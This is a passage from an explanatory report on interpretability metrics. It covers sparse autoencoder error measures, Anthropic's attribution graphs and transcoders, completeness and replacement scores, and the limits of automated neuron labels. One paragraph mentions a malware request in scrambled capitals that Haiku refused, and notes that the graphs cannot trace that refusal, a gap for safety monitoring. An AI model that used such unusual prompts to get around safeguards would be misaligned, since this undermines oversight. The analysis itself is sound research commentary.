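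But better agreement between SAEs doesn't mean better coverage. Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on the size of feature activations in GPT-2, without a bypass. The share of top features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while the FVU outside the dominant direction stayed at about 0.139.

### Where the problem is small

The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected. Their top-ranked features already matched well between SAEs, and the bypass lowered their reconstruction error by only about 1%. Even so, total FVU understated the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 3.3 in one model and 4.5 in the other.

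How researchers prepare the activations often matters more than which model they use. Delisle and Tan checked several sets of published SAEs by dividing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction by the total FVU. A ratio of 1 means that the total FVU equals the FVU outside the dominant direction.

- For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the median ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05.
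- For Gemma Scope 2, the median was 2.1.
- For Qwen Scope, it was about 99. It fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, much as the developers had done in training.

OpenAI's SAEs do well because the developers first rescale every activation to the same length, so no token can dominate. When Delisle and Tan measured one of these SAEs on the original scale, its ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out only the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7% after the same step. The share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it is more than 90% in the middle of the model but only 11% at the last layer.

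Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and ignored the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations there can't have distorted their split between linear and nonlinear error. But a few Gemma Scope SAEs have higher ratios, including 1.56 at a layer next to the one in the paper's fitted curve, so the curve's FVU values may still be somewhat too low.

### Why the measures don't convert into one another

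The percentage of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained cannot be converted into a percentage of the model's behavior that it misses. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) describes the activations, while added loss and KL divergence describe two different changes in the model's predictions, so the three metrics do not estimate a single unexplained share.

The table of models above shows that FVU and added loss can rank models very differently. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU but, narrowly, the lowest added loss. Using the FVU outside the dominant direction doesn't solve this, because Pythia-70M has the lowest value on that measure and the second-highest added loss. Comparisons between models are imperfect, since the models divide text into different tokens and start from different losses. But the measures can also rank SAEs for the same model differently. Delisle and Tan trained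 some SAEs on activations rescaled so that every direction varied by a similar amount, then undid the rescaling before measuring.

| Model | Training | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rescaled | 0.0010 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Rescaled | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 4.136 |

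Rescaling more than doubled the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in Qwen, yet the model predicted text better. GPT-2 predicted text slightly worse after rescaling, even though its FVU outside the dominant direction fell slightly.

Loss and KL divergence can come apart too. Suppose the intact model gives the right token a probability of 50% and two wrong tokens 40% and 10%. If an SAE swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss doesn't change at all, but the KL divergence is

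0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.42

Averaging can also hide changes in loss, because increases on some inputs cancel decreases on others, as happened in the tests of causal scrubbing. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel in this way.

A small amount of variance can have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers built directions from how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in its activations. They split each concept vector into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part contained a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part of one concept for the same part of another put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%.

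Shi and colleagues found no replication of this experiment, which used a company's private models. The experiment also didn't test whether SAEs preserve the influential part of a concept vector. An SAE that lost only that part would probably fail at the task despite an FVU of about 0.07, while one that kept only that part might still do fairly well with an FVU of about 0.93.

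## Attribution graphs and feature circuits

An SAE describes a model's activations at one point, so it can't show how the model got from a prompt to an answer. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace the steps in between. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are mostly learned features, and its edges are the effects of one node on another.

Anthropic introduced the best-known version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method using an 18-layer research model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Both papers acknowledge large gaps, but a reader could easily miss them because the model behind each graph gives exactly the same output as the original model, no matter how little the features explain.

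### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which predict each layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version they use, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

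Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the feature activations and ŷ(l) is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets lower ones to zero. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active at each token, and an error of 21.7%.

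With the transcoder trained, the researchers build a graph in five steps.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, along with the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. They swap in the transcoder features and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at the recorded values. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.
3. At every layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. In the graph, this constant is an error node.
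4. They compute the edges. The edge from a feature to a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.
5. They prune the graph by removing nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote a word with the right letter in the right position, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by directing attention, and the method takes attention patterns as given.

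Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges, which can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the groups, which is the picture most readers remember. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

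### Why exact agreement is no evidence

Error nodes make the output match by definition. Suppose an MLP computes x², and x is 3 on a given prompt. The table shows three possible substitutes for the MLP, each with an error node that makes up the difference.

| Substitute | Its output at x = 3 | Error node | Total at x = 3 | Total at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 3x | 9 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
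| Always 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The real MLP, x² | 9 | none | 9 | 16 |

All three substitutes match the MLP exactly at x = 3, including the one that ignores its input. The substitute 3x needs no error node there, but it still computes the wrong function. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point by comparing their model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

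Changing the input reveals differences between the substitute models, so the researchers test their graphs by changing features and checking whether the real model reacts as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the real model. When the researchers made the same changes in the substitute and the real model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

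These tests are more lenient than they may sound. The researchers kept attention frozen in the real model too. In the case studies, they usually chose the range of layers where a change had the largest effect, and they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value before the prediction changed. They also point out that their method nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so only the later knock-on effects test whether the graph is correct.

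For example, Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The researchers' interventions supported this separation better than they supported the exact arithmetic. When the researchers reversed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, which seems to fit the account because 9 + 9 also ends in 8. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

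### Removing the error nodes

A harder test is to drop the error nodes and replace the MLPs entirely with the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Its attention layers run normally on the transcoder's output, so an error in an early layer can disrupt every layer after it.

With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy predictions. Even when the top tokens match, the other probabilities may differ. The 50% figure is also for the research model, whereas Anthropic's most widely reported findings are based on Haiku.

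Marks, Rager and colleagues had met the same problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (first released in 2024). They connected SAE features into circuits for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Hanna and Mueller later built on this approach to study garden path sentences. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand were small and reproduced only part of the model's preference for the right verb. Larger circuits reproduced more of it, but they could include error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream sharply reduced faithfulness, and adding more features couldn't restore it. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced faithfulness less, because each of those outputs is only one addition to the stream.

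A circuit with error nodes can still be informative. If disabling a feature changes the model's answer, the feature mattered, whatever else the graph contains. But the error nodes also contribute to the circuit's output, so a faithfulness score that includes them partly measures the effect of components that nobody has interpreted.

### What Anthropic said and what others repeated

In the companion paper, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they described the published examples as success cases. The estimate depends on which prompts they tried and what they found satisfying, so it doesn't mean they understood a quarter of Haiku. Even for a successful prompt, Ameisen and colleagues call the circuits "only a partial description" of the computation.

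Perhaps the largest omission is how attention patterns form, because the graphs hold them fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. An induction head would have attended to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt", so older methods explain this case better, and the researchers concede that one could see their graph as "a kind of regression". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers say they found many cases where this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". Kamath and colleagues later developed a method for explaining attention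 through features, intended to fill this gap.

Error nodes can also hide the entire mechanism behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for using the graphs in safety work, because people who want to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

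Other gaps would remain even if the transcoder made no errors on the prompt.

- Graphs show only active features by default. Haiku declines to answer some questions because of "can't answer" features, which known names switch off. To explain an answer about a known person, researchers have to notice that these features are missing, and a model has tens of millions of inactive ones.
- Features can be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features promote that word.
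- Labels can be wrong. On addition, where the researchers could check every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text. They expected labels in vaguer areas, such as refusals, to be worse.

Anthropic's public presentation was bolder than this list. Its announcement for general readers was titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which suggests that the method follows whatever the model is thinking. Scientific American quoted Jack Lindsey, who worked on both papers, as saying "We're building tools to read the model's mind". He was describing unfinished tools, but reading a model's mind suggests far more than producing a graph that researchers found useful for a quarter of their prompts.

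Some retellings kept the scope of the claims. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, Willison quoted Anthropic's description of the method as tracing the steps for "a specific input prompt", and said that similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages were "hinting at" generalisation. Others dropped the qualification. A comment on Anthropic's Alignment Forum post about the papers, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that in rhyming "Claude decides on the word that the line should end with" and then works out the rest, and that it does much the same in maths. The papers had shown these mechanisms in selected examples, but the comment presents them as how Claude rhymes and calculates in general, and does not mention that most prompts had yielded no satisfying graph.

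### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the gaps in a graph. To compute both, they take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is then the total strength of all paths from it to the output, where the strength of a path is the product of its edge weights.

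The **completeness score** asks how much of each node's input comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes. It averages these shares over all nodes that receive input, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (It has little to do with the circuit completeness that Wang and colleagues tested.)

The **replacement score** asks how much influence reaches the output from the prompt's tokens without coming from an error node anywhere along the way.

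In an invented graph, one token feeds feature A, A feeds B, B feeds C, and C feeds the output. The three features and the output each get 90% of their input from the node before them and 10% from an error node.

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input from errors | Influence that starts in errors here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.000 | 10% | 0.100 |
| C | 0.900 | 10% | 0.090 |
| B | 0.810 | 10% | 0.081 |
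| A | 0.729 | 10% | 0.073 |
| Total | 3.439 | | 0.344 |

The completeness score is 0.90 because every node gets 90% of its input from something other than an error. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. A chain with ten such steps would still have a completeness score of 0.90, but its replacement score would be about 0.35.

The definitions imply a simple relationship between the two:

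1 − replacement = N × (1 − completeness)

where N is the average number of steps from the output back to a token or an error. In the example, N is 3.439, and 3.439 × 0.1 is 0.344. For a given completeness score, a graph with longer paths has a lower replacement score.

The same thing happens with a real prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones trained separately for each layer, using the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone".

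| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement | Steps implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

The two graphs are about equally complete when judged node by node. The cross-layer graph has a much higher replacement score mostly because its paths are shorter.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. A transcoder that skips steps can therefore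 raise the replacement score while making the account of the mechanism less accurate.

Pruning lowers the scores because influence from the removed nodes counts as error. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and its score to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Quoting the full graph's score beside a picture of the pruned graph makes the picture look more complete than it is.

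### Comparing published scores

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report some of the newer scores in *Cross-Layer TopK*, for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method gives each token a fixed number of active features, and the transcoder determines how these are distributed among the layers. They compared it with three alternatives on the same 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Completeness | Replacement |
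|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| TopK across layers and tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The paper's method, shown in the bottom row, scores best on every measure, but the improvement is small compared with the gap that remains. More than a third of the influence on the output still comes from errors, even with a completeness score above 0.9. The formula gives an average of about 3.9 steps, close to the number in the invented chain.

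JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction of the four but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the score to its larger number of active features, which offer more paths for influence. The average FVU also hides large differences between layers. With the same number of features in every layer, FVU ranged from under 4% in the last layer to more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

CLT-Forge, an open-source library for cross-layer transcoders that Draye and colleagues released in March 2026, has higher published scores of 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. These don't show that its transcoders explain more than Zhuo and colleagues' do, because scores depend on the model, the size of the dictionary, the number of active features, the prompts and the amount of pruning. A difference of 0.04 can be meaningful within a study that holds most of these constant, as Zhuo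 and colleagues' does, but even a much larger difference between studies may not be.

Following Ameisen and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues tested only predictions that the model got right without being too confident. The correct token also had to be rare and could not appear earlier in the prompt. This last condition excludes cases like "Aunt Sally", where the model has to find an earlier copy of the answer. Including such cases wouldn't necessarily lower the scores, because the scores are calculated with the attention weights taken as given. A graph that only connects one "Sally" to the next could therefore score very well.

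A perfect replacement score doesn't require an explanation either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph leaves nothing for the error nodes to account for, even though nobody has interpreted the neurons.

### Good reconstruction and good predictions

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who both have ties to Anthropic, asked whether transcoders are needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already found compact circuits of ordinary neurons, so they compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and zeroes the rest. A neuron in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and they treated the two cases as separate features.

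On its own, this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the pruned neurons had an FVU above 1, so they reconstructed the MLP's output less well than its average would. Shabalin and Piotrowski then passed the pruned output y through a trained linear map:

ŷ = W y + b

They trained W and b to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They also trained a version with a skip connection, which feeds the layer's input straight to its output through another trained matrix. The general pattern held across the models they tested.

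| Substitute for the MLPs | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned neurons with the linear map | Higher than transcoders | Lower than transcoders |
| The same with a skip connection | Lower than transcoders | Little further change |
| Transcoders | In between | Highest of the three |

With only the linear map, the neurons reconstruct the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders do but preserve the model's predictions better. Adding the skip connection corrects the reconstruction but hardly affects the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

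The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because their linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which they do better. Transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction and sparsity, so giving them a similar correction might narrow or close the gap. The result is still good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better prediction, but it is weaker evidence that neurons are the better basis for a replacement model.

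Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, because it depends on the errors that the graph adds back. It doesn't measure how well a replacement model predicts. In graphs with 10 to 100 active features per token, the neurons scored lower than Google's published Gemma Scope transcoders, even though the corrected neurons preserved predictions better. (The neurons did not score lower than the TopK transcoders in the comparison.) Someone who chose a method by its replacement score could therefore pick the replacement model that predicts less well.

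Preserving predictions doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, so the researchers also compared how transcoders and MLPs respond to tiny changes in their input. In the earlier example, 3x matches x² at x = 3, but its slope there is 3, while the slope of x² is 6. A layer with many inputs and outputs has a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's, where 1 would mean the same direction.

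Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely resemble a single neuron in both input and output. These features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05. Across 13 published transcoders, neuron-like features were usually a minority of the dictionary but accounted for roughly half or more of the activity in late layers.

The other features also depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron-like. In some transcoders, many of the remaining features had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. If a graph runs mainly through features like these, another training run could produce a different graph for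 the same prompt that has similar reconstruction error and matches the model's output just as exactly.

The other features can still be useful. When the researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the transcoder feature they selected responded most strongly to text containing the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. The transcoder also had a clean feature for the colour red, where the model itself used several neurons with mixed meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself represents these concepts and how much the transcoder introduced them. Most of their tests used transcoders trained for one layer at a time. Their results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary, but in the two they examined, features that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less.

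## Written descriptions of neurons and features

Attribution graphs are readable because researchers give the features short written labels. Each label is a further claim that none of the scores described so far test. A feature can contribute to a good reconstruction even if its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in their own labels when they could check them on addition. Large dictionaries have millions of features, so researchers often have another language model write the labels. The best-known set, which GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, did much worse in direct tests than expected from its own scores.

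### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI.

1. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a large body of text and recorded how active each neuron was at every token.
2. They showed GPT-4 some passages with one neuron's activations marked, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
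3. They gave GPT-4 only the description and some passages, and it predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
4. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

In its announcement of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI wrote that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". It counted over 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI added that most of these well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

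The title implies more than this, but the team carefully defined a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which leaves out its weaker responses. OpenAI also warned that the descriptions cover only what a neuron responds to, not how it affects later layers. A neuron that fires on full stops might help later layers capitalize the next word or count sentences, and its description would be the same in either case.

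### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure two different ways a description can be wrong. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the description predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that actually occur. A description that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision.

Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score for this neuron, even though the neuron doesn't fire on most uses of the word. Bills and colleagues knew about this problem from the start, since in their list of contributions they credit Leo Gao with discovering the neuron and first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

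In a hypothetical sample of 10 million tokens of text, "stop" occurs 1,000 times, and the neuron fires on the 100 occurrences that follow "don't" or "can't".

| Label | Predicted activations | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "stop" after any negative word | 160 | 100 | 63% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

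Nine out of ten predictions from the label "stop" are wrong. If the neuron is equally active each time it fires, the correlation between predicted and actual activity over the whole text is about 0.32. But OpenAI's score used ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five drawn at random. The label does well on the strongest passages because they all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop". With passages of 64 tokens, fewer than 1 in 170 contains any other "stop", so about 97% of the time the five random passages include none and the label can get a perfect score.

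The problem therefore comes more from the choice of passages than from the use of correlation. Gao and colleagues point out that it gets worse in large SAEs because their features are rarer and more specific, so random text hardly ever contains the passages that would show a label is too broad, which are those that match the label but don't activate the feature.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes an alternative in which a language model writes new text to fit the label and researchers check whether the feature fires. This tests precision more directly, but the result depends on what the model writes. If every sentence it writes for the label "stop" contains "don't", the label will pass even if the feature fires only on "don't".

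Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. Gao and colleagues show five of the strongest examples for one SAE feature, and all five contain "Academy" or its Polish equivalent. The label "Academy" would not cover two of the five examples drawn at random from all the text that activates the feature, one about a museum called the Hall of Flame and the other about a journal called *Archive for Rational Mechanics and Analysis*.

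Even a high average score across a whole dictionary doesn't show that its features reflect anything the model learned. Features from SAEs trained on the activations of transformers with random weights can get automated scores surprisingly close to those of features from a fully trained model. A transformer with random weights still receives real text, so some of its features may pick out particular words, which are easy to describe.

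### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether the passages fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

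The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, when a description implied that a neuron would fire, the neuron did not fire about a third of the time, and the description left out half of the inputs that did activate the neuron. Vague wording does not easily explain the errors in these examples.

| Description | The neuron fired on | It did not fire on | It also fired in a sentence about |
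|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | the Declaration of Independence |
| Reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "themselves" | "herself" | a doorknob |
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "most people" | "most talented" | palpable hostility |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. It averaged 0.56 for GPT-4's descriptions and zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain real information. But among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with a higher F1. (The correlation was −0.1, although scores between 0.8 and 1 leave little room for a relationship to show.)

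This test is stricter than OpenAI's claim requires in two ways. It counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim was about the strongest ones. It also gives rare members of a category as much weight as common ones, so a description of a neuron that fires on "red" but not "magenta" would have higher precision on ordinary text than it does here. The results show that someone who reads "days of the week" as a full account of when the neuron fires will often be wrong, but not that OpenAI miscalculated its scores.

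Later work suggests that the accuracy of descriptions depends heavily on the model being described. In the 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, descriptions were much more accurate for a model trained to have specialised neurons than for an ordinary one.

A description can also be too vague to test. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another description has a neuron responding to sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", so it is unclear whether firing on a question mark would contradict it. As with the hypotheses in causal scrubbing, a description that rules out less is harder to refute, and some of its apparent accuracy may come from readers interpreting it charitably.

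### Do the labelled neurons affect the output?

Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions as causal claims. If a set of neurons carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving those neurons the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001.

They applied this kind of swap to tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. In each task they ranked the neurons in three ways, swapped a growing share from the top of each ranking and counted how often the answer changed as expected. The first ranking used GPT-4's scores for descriptions that mentioned the relevant concept, the second used how closely each neuron's measured activity followed the concept in the test inputs, and the third was random.

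GPT-4's ranking did about as well as the random one, though somewhat better for neurons described as responding to numbers. The ranking by measured activity did far better than both. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So the relevant neurons existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

OpenAI had never claimed that the descriptions covered what neurons do to the output, so this result mainly counts against using the labels to choose which neurons to edit. It may also be due more to the neurons than to the written labels. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, and concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit. Hanna and Mueller's manual labels for SAE features did better, since changing the labelled features reversed the model's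 reading of garden path sentences.

### Running a model on its descriptions

Precision and recall are measured one feature at a time, so they don't show how much of a model's performance a whole set of descriptions preserves. A reconstruction score does measure performance, but it uses the SAE's real activations, whether or not anyone can interpret them. The 98.2% and the 10% for GPT-4 both have this limitation. Gao and colleagues proposed a test that combines both kinds of measurement.

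1. Write a description of every feature in the SAE.
2. Use the descriptions alone to predict each feature's activation at each token.
3. Multiply the predictions for each feature by a constant that brings them as close as possible to its real activations.
4. Pass the predictions through the SAE's decoder, put the result into the model in place of the real residual stream and measure the loss.

If s is the predicted value and a the real one, the constant is

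c = E[s × a] / E[s²]

where E is the average over a set of training tokens. Suppose that the feature in the earlier example has an activation of 5 whenever it fires, and that a label predicts 1 wherever it applies. For the label "stop", c is (100 × 5) / 1,000, or 0.5. The model then receives a faint signal of 0.5 at all 1,000 occurrences of "stop" instead of a strong signal of 5 at 100 of them. The squared error is 90% of what it would be if the feature were always off. The narrower label, "stop" after "don't", gives the right value of 5 but misses 40 of the 100 activations, so its error is 40%. On OpenAI's original score, the broad label could look perfect. Here it does much worse than the narrow one.

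Predicting every feature's activations with GPT-4 would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph. It describes a feature as a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards. To build a pattern, the method takes a passage that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly, and checks which tokens in that ending can be blanked out. The method works much better for some features than others. Gao and colleagues show one feature whose patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another whose patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

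They ran the full test at a layer three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. With their best SAE, the model running on descriptions predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it. However, the descriptions lost most of what the SAE had preserved. The 2024 version of the paper mentions only the favourable comparison, while the published version adds that most of the SAE's reconstruction "remains unexplained".

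A bigram model is a weak baseline because it uses only the current token. But the low result is partly due to the method. Token patterns can't express ideas such as "text inside quotation marks", which Gao and colleagues had found among GPT-2's features, so good English descriptions might preserve much more. Larger SAEs with fewer active features also did better on this test. Gao and colleagues report the test only for GPT-2 small, so there is no figure for how much of GPT-4's performance its labels would preserve.

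### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which make the written description part of the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that training an NLA this way doesn't make its descriptions true.

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector where a word would normally enter the model and writes a few short phrases about it. The reconstructor estimates the original vector from those phrases alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the written description serves the same purpose as the list of active features in an SAE. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance in the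 activations at one layer.

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction doesn't test whether a description is complete, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation. Suppose a description says that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, deleting the second doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Replacing the second with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, makes the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new words shift the reconstructed vector.

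Anthropic's researchers tested part of this by removing single claims about the input text from the descriptions. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, so reconstruction does favour true claims to some extent. But the pattern was noisy, and false claims close to the real topic were penalised less than unrelated ones. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. None of the removed claims was about what the model was doing with the information, which is what people most want to know.

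Anthropic's researchers also had evidence from editing the descriptions. At the end of a line of verse, an NLA description indicated that Claude planned to use "rabbit" as the next rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme. In another experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description about even numbers, and the model's answers changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state in this second experiment affects the model's choice, but note that it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards a particular output.

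The paper's conclusion goes too far in calling the reconstruction score "completely insensitive" to what a description says about a state's role. The paper concedes earlier that changing such words can alter the reconstruction, so a false claim about a state's role may sometimes lower the score. Still, a good score doesn't show that any particular claim about the model's reasoning is true.

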